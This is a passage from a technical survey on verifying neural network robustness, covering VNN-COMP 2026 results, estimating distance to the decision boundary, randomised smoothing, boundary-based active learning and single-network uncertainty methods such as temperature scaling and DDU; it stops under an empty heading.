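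Some verifiers use zonotopes instead of separate linear bounds. A zonotope stores each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. On the right half of the example, x is 0.5 + 0.5e and x + 1 is 1.5 + 0.5e, so e cancels when the program subtracts one expression from the other. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that weighted sums pass through a zonotope exactly, while each nonlinear unit needs a linear approximation and an allowance for its error. Those allowances add unknowns, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that capping the number of unknowns saves time but loosens the bounds.

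Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard programs must fit the network's weights and all the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics processor. They adapt techniques from training large models to split this data across several processors.

### The 2026 competition

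The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The organisers ran them on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools used a machine with one A10G graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory. Each problem had its own time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

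α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds with tuned slopes, but it never splits a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. These results suggest that it is easy to demonstrate a change of answer and hard to prove that there is none, which fits the theory.

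| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
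| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The largest network in the table has the perfect score, and networks about two thousand times smaller have the lowest, but the problems were not equally difficult. For the last three rows, the problem setters had removed those that basic linear bounds could already solve.

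The 18 VGG16 problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each and spent about 18 minutes on each of the other three. Vibecheck proved 16, and two other tools proved 15.

The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with only about 60% accuracy. Every pixel value could change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, and the time limit was 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases, Vibecheck proved 111, and PyRAT proved 70.

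The results list a tool called ACT as solving all 200 transformer problems, at about one second each. Ladner and colleagues don't explain this result, and there are reasons to be wary of it. ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition. The transformer problems are also poor at exposing false proofs, as their designers acknowledge. A false proof is caught only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples.

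Errors in verifiers are not rare. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Troxell and colleagues found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers by testing them on networks whose robustness they had already proved by hand. Because of rounding, a network's answer very close to the boundary can also depend on the order in which a computer does the additions, so even a correct proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the running program.

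### What makes a proof hard

The number of inputs that can vary often matters more than the number of parameters. With few inputs, a verifier can cut the input range itself into small boxes. In the example above, plain intervals would have been enough to finish the proof if the right half had been cut into three equal slices, each with a bound of about −0.17. Cutting two inputs into three slices each gives nine boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. Li and colleagues prove that, for shallow networks with a fixed number of inputs, the number of rounds their solver needs grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs.

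A larger allowed change makes more units unstable, as happened to the first unit of the example when the range doubled. Changing a single pixel of a large photograph affects only the early units that take input from that part of the picture, and the other early units stay fixed. This is how a verifier can handle a network with 138 million parameters. Another set of problems in the competition involves camera movements in a room. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of these 100 problems, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a robot's camera moves between one frame and the next.

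How hard a function is to verify can also depend on how the network computes it. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make stable units unstable without changing any output. The boundary and every input's distance from it stay the same, but the proof gets harder. On a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems, while PyRAT solved 78%.

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so that training favors networks with tight bounds. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the proofs can still be slow. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. α,β-CROWN was given up to 1,000 seconds per image to verify each classifier on 10,000 test images. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or about 5%. Those unfinished attempts alone would take about 35 days on one machine.

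| CIFAR-10 network | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the answer stable. At 2/255 the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but the ranking is unsettled because some proofs are unfinished. If all the unfinished cases turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

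At 8/255 few tasks ran out of time, but this larger guarantee was available only for a much less accurate classifier, with an accuracy of about 57%. Training a robust network is also hard in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding weights that make a ReLU classifier robust at even one input belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be strictly harder than NP. Even so, training made the six classifiers robust at many inputs.

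### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi propose using these methods while a classifier is in operation. Their scheme, Counter-Attack, searches within ε of each new input for a point that the classifier labels differently, and flags the input if it finds one. An exact search is guaranteed to flag every input that is too close to the boundary and no others, but it can take exponentially long. Faster methods guarantee only part of this. A heuristic search for counterexamples may miss some inputs that are too close, though it never flags one wrongly. A method based on bounds catches all of them but may also flag safe inputs.

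The second kind of error is better for a learner that can ask for help, because it only leads to an unnecessary question. The learner would stop the verifier after a fixed time and treat any input without a proof as too close to the boundary. How often it would have to ask depends on the network and on ε. With the CIFAR-10 classifiers above, the learner could act with a correct and provably stable answer on at best 66% of all images for ε = 2/255, and on about 35% for ε = 8/255. It would also act on any images with wrong but provably stable answers, which certified accuracy doesn't count.

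Such a check is too slow for some uses. The quickest VGG16 proofs took nine seconds, which would be short enough for a doctor reading a retinal scan but too long for a car approaching a junction.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their central operation, attention, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and then applies softmax to the results. Unlike a ReLU, these products and the exponentials in softmax have no on and off states in which they become linear, so splitting their ranges tightens the bounds without making them exact. The competition's transformer problems used shallow, narrow networks for this reason, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

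In the competition's language problems, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the classifier that takes those numbers as input, which has about 4,000 parameters. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings that keep the meaning and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists of numbers. The two leading tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample doesn't always mean that some rewording would fool the system.

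*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a method based on zonotopes to the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The aim is to show that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) stays ahead of all 50,256 alternatives when its input changes slightly. The method was tested on 50 samples for each size of change, and it certified 40% of them for changes of up to 0.002.

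Part of that calculation relies on an estimated bound, which the method doubles for safety. Multiplying the estimate by 1.5 certified 54% of the samples but produced some false certificates. Doubling it produced no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the margin always holds. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) also addresses GPT-type models, and its subtitle describes the work as a step "towards" a way of representing sets of values in large models of this type.

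Even a strict proof of this kind would cover one token and a small numerical neighbourhood, but a user who rewords a question changes whole words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that checking every possible text is infeasible because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that can only run the model and observe its output may have to try them all. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A proof about text therefore needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all sentences matching a given pattern, and a way to reason about the whole set at once.

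## Approximating the distance, and what it is worth

The hardness results rule out fast methods that are guaranteed to work on every network, but a fast method could still approximate the distance closely on nearly every photograph, and that may be enough for a learner.

The first-order estimate, which divides the score gap by the size of its gradient, takes the least computation. It needs only one forward pass to get the scores and one backward pass per rival class to get the gradients, so it is practical even for very large networks.

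### Searching for a nearby boundary point

The small network with score ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 shows how methods that take little compute can be inaccurate. At the input (0.1, 3), both units are on, the score is 2.1 and the gradient is (1, 1), which has length √2. The first-order estimate is therefore 2.1/√2, or about 1.48. The true distance is 2.00, to the corner of the boundary at (0, 1). The estimate is too small because the first unit switches off after a short move to the left, after which the score falls more slowly.

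A program can instead look for a point where the answer changes. The simplest search moves straight against the gradient until it reaches the boundary. From (0.1, 3), it goes to (−1.9, 1), a distance of 2.83.

DeepFool, a search algorithm from 2016, recalculates the direction as it goes. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) describes it as alternating between approximating the classifier with a linear one around the current point and moving to that linear classifier's decision boundary. In this example, it first moves a distance of 1.48 to (−0.95, 1.95), where only the second unit is on, and then straight down to (−0.95, 1), which is 2.26 from the start.

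| Method | Distance from (0.1, 3) |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 1.48 |
| Straight search against the gradient | 2.83 |
| DeepFool | 2.26 |
| True distance | 2.00 |

Any boundary point that a search finds gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The search may miss a closer point, so it gives no lower bound, and its result, like a distance measured within a slice, can make an input look safer than it is. The first-order estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It is too small at (0.1, 3) and infinite at (−1, −1), where the gradient is zero and a search that follows the gradient can't start.

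In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) compared these shortcuts on a 12-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs as ships or planes. The network's inputs were 200 numbers (wavelet coefficients) summarising each picture, instead of its pixels. For each picture, they ran several optimisation programs to find the closest boundary point they could.

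For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the first-order estimate was about half the closest distance found. For some images further away, it was too small by a factor of 20 or more. Searching along the gradient was much more accurate, giving on average 1.06 times the closest distance found, but in 7% of cases the search left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. The network used smooth units, so the factor of 20 may not carry over to ReLU networks. The reference distances themselves came from a search, although the different programs almost always ended at the same point.

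A standard attack can be a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary, because many attacks look for the most damaging change within a fixed radius rather than the smallest change that flips the answer. With a radius of 0.5, one such attack altered a picture by 0.494, although the boundary was only 0.178 away. For another picture, whose closest known boundary point was 2.14 away, a search within 0.5 would fail and give no distance.

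### How close the searches come

The best evidence that heuristics can approximate the distance with little compute comes from Marro and Lombardi. They ran seven heuristics on each image and kept the closest point that any of them found. Six were attack algorithms, including DeepFool, and the seventh added random noise. For comparison, an exact solver computed the true distance, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The test covered about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine small networks per dataset.

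| Dataset | Search settings | Average overestimate | Within 1/255 of the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Strong | 4.09% | 79.8% |
| MNIST | Faster | 4.65% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 2.21% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faster | 2.04% | 98.7% |

The faster searches took about eight hours on one desktop computer, or under a second per distance. The full study, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster.

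The errors were also predictable. A straight-line formula that converts the estimated distance into the true one explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Marro and Lombardi point out that a search that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as good as an exact method for many purposes, because a program could correct for the overestimate.

These numbers are impressive, but the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks were right at most 56% of the time. The comparison also leaves out images for which the solver failed to establish the exact distance (about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), and the searches may do worse on those. The larger problem is that fitting a correction requires exact distances, which nobody has for large networks. A correction fitted on small networks might still work on large ones, but there is no direct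 way to check.

Accuracy to within 1/255, one step of pixel brightness, means less when the true distances are small. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, they only went up to about 0.03, or eight such steps.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing can provide a lower bound on the distance for networks much too large for a verifier. It adds random Gaussian noise separately to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier with its own decision boundary, and the bound applies to that boundary rather than the original network's.

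Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common class comes up with probability p, which is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with a Euclidean length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of the distribution below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

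The linear classifier with boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 shows where the formula comes from. The input (1, 1) is 0.4 from the line, which is 0.8 standard deviations if σ is 0.5. About 78.8% of noisy copies therefore stay on the same side, and the formula gives 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.788) = 0.4, exactly the distance to the line. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so if a class gets 78.8% of the noisy copies at this σ, shifting the input by less than 0.4 can't remove its majority, whatever the shape of the boundary.

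A radius of 1.16 limits the total change. If that change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, each value can change by only about 0.021, or roughly five brightness steps.

The method needs many runs because a program can't observe p directly and has to estimate a safe lower limit for it from a sample. The next table shows the radius the program could guarantee with 99.9% statistical confidence and σ = 0.5 if every noisy copy received the same answer.

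| Runs of the network | Lower limit on p | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation per decision but increases the radius by only about half. Increasing σ raises the radius without more runs, but heavy noise hides the content of the picture, so the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes. Developers usually have to train the network on noisy images for smoothing to work well. The method also needs inputs where adding noise makes sense, so it suits pixels but not words.

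### Far from the boundary and far from the data

Even the exact distance to the boundary does not always indicate that an input is unfamiliar. In the small ReLU network from earlier, the input (100, 100) has a score of 199, a distance to the boundary of 199/√2, or about 141, and a confidence that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁶. With the same trained weights, these numbers would be the same whether the training data surrounded (100, 100) or all lay within a few units of the origin, because neither the distance nor the confidence is calculated from the data once the weights are fixed.

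Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in ReLU networks generally. Such a network has finitely many linear regions, each convex, so a straight ray from the origin can never re-enter a region it has left. The ray must therefore eventually reach a region that it never leaves.

Inside that last region, every class score is a linear function of distance along the ray. Unless two classes have scores that rise at exactly the same rate, one class's score eventually exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax confidence approaches 1. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same linear weights in the region the ray finally stays in.

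The distance to the boundary grows too. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so the gap between any two class scores can change no faster than some maximum rate, L. Closing a gap of size G therefore takes a move of at least G/L. If the gap between the leading class and every other class grows in proportion to the distance travelled, so does this minimum move.

The small network has an exception in the region where both units are off. At (−100, −100), the score is −1 and the confidence in class B is 0.73, and neither changes as the input moves further out in that direction. Hein and colleagues consider such flat regions hard to imagine in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. The distance to the boundary still grows in this region, reaching 101 at (−100, −100), so distance is more misleading than confidence here.

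Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't move infinitely far from the data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, though the same technique can in principle produce inputs within the allowed range that the network classifies with high confidence. The theorem is more directly relevant to inputs without natural limits, such as some medical measurements.

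Other common uncertainty scores also stop tracking distance from the data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove that, under a mild condition on the final regions, four scores settle at fixed values as one input value grows without limit. The scores are softmax confidence, entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes), the variance between several networks' predictions, and mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. The result also covers ensembles of ReLU networks.

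The fixed value can still be high enough to serve as a warning if several networks settle on different classes, because their disagreement stays high. Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on a simple two-dimensional dataset fit this, since mutual information was lowest around the training data, and an ensemble trained to be diverse had less obvious regions of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one. The theorem shows that these scores stop responding to distance from the data, but not that they always miss unfamiliar inputs.

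Some methods change the network so that it is less confident on inputs far from the training data, for example by adding an extra class, as in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023). In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023), Yousefzadeh tried to keep the decision boundary as a signal and add a second signal based on the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points.

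The two signals complement each other in simple cases. An input halfway between two clusters of training points lies inside the hull, but the boundary probably passes nearby. The input (100, 100) is far from the boundary but also far outside the hull of any data gathered around the origin.

The paper also shows that boundary distance and softmax confidence can be closely linked. It examines a vision transformer that summarises each image as 768 numbers, called features, and measures distances between those features instead of between pixels. The average distance to the boundary is 5. Any image at least 5.07 from the boundary gets a confidence of at least 90%, and any image within 0.42 gets at most 60%. An unfamiliar image far from this model's boundary therefore also gets high confidence, so softmax confidence can't reveal that it is unfamiliar.

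The paper's results section says only "To be added", so there are no numbers to support its claims about detecting unfamiliar inputs, and we don't know how well the combined measure works. The hull is also less useful when inputs have hundreds of independent features, because nearly every new input then falls outside the hull of any realistic training set. A learner that asked about all of them would ask almost constantly, so it would need to measure how far outside the hull each input lies and ask only about those beyond a chosen threshold.

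### Choosing which examples to label

Most direct comparisons of boundary distance and uncertainty come from active learning, in which a program repeatedly chooses unlabelled examples for a person to label and retrains the network with the new labels. This resembles asking for help, but success is measured by how accurate the network becomes, not by how many mistakes the questions prevent.

Ducoffe and Precioso used DeepFool to find the images closest to the boundary and requested labels for them. They compared this method with choosing the images whose predictions had the highest entropy and with random selection. Each figure below is the average accuracy over five trials after 1,000 labels.

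| Dataset and network | Boundary distance | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 98.02% | 96.41% | 95.31% |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 98.59% | 94.60% | 94.46% |
| Quick-Draw sketches, LeNet5 | 91.09% | 89.09% | 89.42% |
| Quick-Draw sketches, VGG8 | 93.91% | 91.03% | 89.94% |
| Shoes and bags, LeNet5 | 99.10% | 98.98% | 98.07% |
| Shoes and bags, VGG8 | 99.50% | 83.75% | 97.08% |

The distance method beats the entropy method in every row, but the comparison isn't fair. For each image it selected, the distance method also added the slightly altered copy that DeepFool had produced, with the same label, so a thousand labels gave it about two thousand training examples. The gains could come from the extra copies rather than the choice of images. In the last row, the entropy method's accuracy was exactly 83.75% after 100, 500, 800 and 1,000 labels, which looks more like a training failure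 than the result of poorly chosen images.

A broader benchmark, *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), gave a less favourable result. It reimplemented 19 methods and ran them with the same type of network. One method estimated boundary distance with an attack called BIM and also trained on the altered images. The scores in the next table are roughly the average accuracy over the whole labelling process.

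| Dataset | Boundary distance | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.80% | 97.23% | 95.70% |
| FashionMNIST | 84.37% | 83.97% | 83.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.97% | 81.30% | 79.67% |
| Chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | 82.97% | 85.70% | 82.83% |

Entropy does better on three of the four datasets, and on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays the distance method barely improves on random choice. The distance method was also extremely slow, because it had to attack every unlabelled image in every round. Zhan and colleagues couldn't finish the experiment on two larger datasets, EMNIST and TinyImageNet. Their result doesn't directly contradict Ducoffe and Precioso's, because it used BIM rather than DeepFool, but it suggests that the advantage Ducoffe and Precioso found isn't general.

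Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Easily Flip-flopped Samples for Deep Active Learning*, avoid the slow search by moving the boundary instead of the input. Among all versions of the classifier that give the input a different label, they take the one that disagrees least with the current classifier, and their measure is the share of all inputs on which the two disagree.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a disc and the boundary is a straight line through its centre. If an input lies 18 degrees from that line, as seen from the centre, rotating the line by 18 degrees is just enough to reach it. This rotation relabels 18/180, or 10%, of the disc, so the measure is 0.1 whether the input is near the centre or at the edge. But the input's Euclidean distance to the line is ten times greater at the edge than a tenth of the way from the centre to the edge, so the two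 measures can rank inputs quite differently.

In a deep network, the program estimates the measure by adding random noise of different sizes to the last layer's weights and recording the smallest disagreement among the altered networks that give the input a new label. The next table shows the average improvement in accuracy over random choice, in percentage points. BADGE is a rival method that is also designed to pick varied examples.

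| Dataset | Cho and colleagues | Entropy | Ensemble of five | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.33 | 2.36 | 2.98 | 3.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.34 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.55 | −0.61 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | −0.21 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The method was also fast. On CIFAR-10 the whole process took 106 minutes, compared with 100 for entropy and 496 for the ensemble, which requires training five networks.

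Part of the advantage comes from variety, because the method avoids choosing many similar images at once. In Cho and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the 20 images closest to the boundary by their measure were the most useful to add when 100 labels had been collected. With 300 labels, the closest 20 overlapped heavily and were no longer the best choice. BADGE also selects for variety, so it is a fairer comparison than entropy, and the method leads it by 0.25 to 0.44 points in the table. In a two-dimensional test with a linear classifier and one label at a time, closeness to the boundary and entropy performed about equally well, as expected, since the two signals are equivalent there.

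People may also struggle to label inputs near the boundary, and Zhan and colleagues note that artificially generated images very close to it can be meaningless to human annotators. Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, use such images by generating a series that changes gradually from one class to another and asking the annotator to mark where the class changes. The answer locates a point on the intended boundary, which an ordinary label doesn't do. On all three datasets they tried, this worked better than labelling single images. The best way to choose where to ask was still to start from the images the classifier was least confident about.

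None of this helps much if the network has learned the wrong distinction. Zhan and colleagues tested a real counterpart to the tank story, using a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. A network trained from scratch relied on the background, and choosing more examples by entropy could lower its accuracy. The same methods worked normally with a network that had first been trained on a large collection of other photographs and relied more on the birds, so a better starting network mattered more here than a better way of choosing examples.

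### Predicting mistakes

A safe learner mainly needs a signal that predicts its mistakes, but direct comparisons of how well boundary distance and uncertainty do this are hard to find. There is more evidence about uncertainty scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) reports a large comparison of methods for detecting an image classifier's errors, including errors on shifted data. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods. It is therefore the baseline that boundary distance would have to beat, although softmax confidence can fail badly on inputs far from the training data.

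*ShiftGuard* (2026) combines softmax confidence and entropy with a different kind of distance. It averages the features of correctly classified images in each class and measures how far a new image's features lie from the average for its predicted class. A logistic regression then turns the three signals into a probability of error. For an image that is average on all three, the fitted formula gives a 4.1% chance of error. Raising the feature distance by one standard deviation, with the other two fixed, increases this to about 7.2%.

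This suggests that distance from known examples adds information beyond softmax confidence, though the formula alone doesn't show how many more errors it helps detect. The individual weights are also hard to interpret. With entropy and feature distance held fixed, higher confidence raises the predicted chance of error, which is possible because confidence and entropy contain much of the same information.

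Unlike the distance to the boundary, feature distance depends directly on where known examples lie, so it could flag an input like (100, 100). But the features come from the same network that makes the predictions. If that network never learned to represent vases, a work surface with a vase on it could have almost the same features as an empty one.

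## Uncertainty estimates from a single network

Softmax confidence requires no extra computation, because a classifier already computes its scores for every input. A few other methods correct this confidence, examine the features behind it or change the network's last layer, and each still needs only about one forward pass per input.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

Suppose a network with three classes gives an input the scores 4, 2 and 0. Softmax takes their exponentials, 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 63, so the top class gets a probability of 0.87. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. At T = 2 the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability drops to 0.67. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability above 0.87.

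Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* how badly the image classifiers of the time needed such a correction. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They suspected that training was partly responsible. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

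To choose the temperature, a program runs the trained network on labelled examples held out from training and picks the T that gives the true labels the highest probability. This takes a fraction of a second and adds one number to the model. It cut the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible correction, which applies a fitted matrix to the scores, raised the CIFAR-100 network's error to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images.

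Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the temperature T has a single best value as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If it makes none, the best value is zero, which makes the network completely certain of every answer. A learner tuned on a small, error-free sample would then never ask for help. One remedy the paper mentions is to keep T from falling below 1.

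Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the network's answer and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that no other linear adjustment of the scores leaves every answer unchanged.

Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, and so which ones a learner queries first, but only when there are three or more classes. At T = 1, an input with scores 2.6, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.871, slightly above the 0.867 of an input with scores 4, 2 and 0. At T = 2, the first input's confidence falls to 0.647 and the second's to 0.665, which reverses their order.

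Temperature scaling can't detect unfamiliar inputs. The same temperature applies to every input, so two inputs with the same scores get the same confidence even if only one resembles the training data. For the input (100, 100) in the small ReLU network from earlier, a temperature of 2 still leaves the confidence within 10⁻⁴³ of 1. Gillis and Trappenberg note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that recalibration doesn't protect against distribution shift either.

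### Measuring distance in the features

Like ShiftGuard, most methods that detect unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the training data measure that distance between features instead of raw pixels. They usually use the features from the last hidden layer.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), described in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), fits a density model to the network's features. After training, DDU runs the training examples through the network once and fits a Gaussian to each class's features, recording their average and spread. For a new input, it sums the densities of its features under all the Gaussians, weighting each class by how common it is. A low total suggests an unfamiliar input. DDU uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities separately to detect inputs that are familiar but ambiguous.

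For example, suppose a network computes two features, and two equally common classes form round clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred on (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The score gap between the classes is then four times the first feature.

| Features | Softmax confidence | Density, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| (2, 8) | 0.9997 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

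The second input lies between the classes, and the third lies far from both. Softmax confidence is low only for the second, while density is notably low for the third. A learner could ask a person to label either kind of input, but the labels would serve different purposes. The third input's label would give the learner information about a kind of input it has not seen before.

Fitting the Gaussians takes a lot of data. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 features, and ImageNet supplies about 1,280 training images per class. That is too few to estimate the spread of a class in every direction, so some simplification is needed, such as using one shared estimate for all classes. This also saves memory, since a separate spread matrix for each of the 1,000 classes would take about 17 gigabytes in total, while a single shared one takes 17 megabytes.

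Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from a new input to stored examples instead of fitting Gaussians. *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation* (2023) does this with the inputs themselves, but the same calculation works on features. Its quick version finds the nearest training example with the predicted label and the nearest with any other label. If those distances are 3 and 7, the input can move by any amount less than (7 − 3)/2 = 2 and still be closer to the predicted class. The reported confidence is how often the classifier was right on held-out inputs with a similar value for this distance.

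This value resembles a distance to the boundary, calculated from data instead of weights, and it has a similar weakness. Distances of 103 and 107 also give 2, although such an input is far from everything in the training set. To detect such inputs, a learner would also have to check the distance to the nearest example. The main drawback is storage, since the ResNet-50 features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images take up about 10 gigabytes. The program also has to search them, or a reduced set, for every new input.

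### Keeping different inputs apart

All of these methods fail if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because a classifier only needs to keep the information that separates its classes. In the example above, the second feature doesn't help separate the two classes. If training had reduced it to zero, the features (2, 8) would have become (2, 0), and no density model or neighbour search could have identified the input as unfamiliar. The coffee robot could fail to detect a vase for the same reason.

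Researchers call this feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which introduced DDU, shows it in two older networks, LeNet and VGG, whose feature densities did not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The paper counters it with residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output to give x + g(x), and spectral normalisation, which limits how much the layers can stretch differences between inputs.

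A residual block, which adds g(x) to its input x, can keep different inputs apart if g is constrained. If g changes by at most half as much as its input does, two inputs a distance of 1 apart are still between 0.5 and 1.5 apart after the block. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since ten such blocks could shrink a difference to about a thousandth of its size. It disappears if g may change as much as its input. A learner also needs the network to preserve the differences that matter to people, but a bound on Euclidean distance treats a difference caused by a vase the same as an equally large one caused by a patch of glare.

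SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) combines this constraint with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process bases its predictions on an input's similarity to the training examples, and its uncertainty rises as that similarity falls. An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates the similarity by passing the network's features through a fixed set of random functions, then learns a weighted sum of their outputs.

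Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use 1,024 random functions and a spectral limit of 6 in *probly*, a software package with a large benchmark. At that limit, the argument about residual blocks doesn't guarantee that features stay apart, though they may still do so in practice.

### Uncertainty in the last layer

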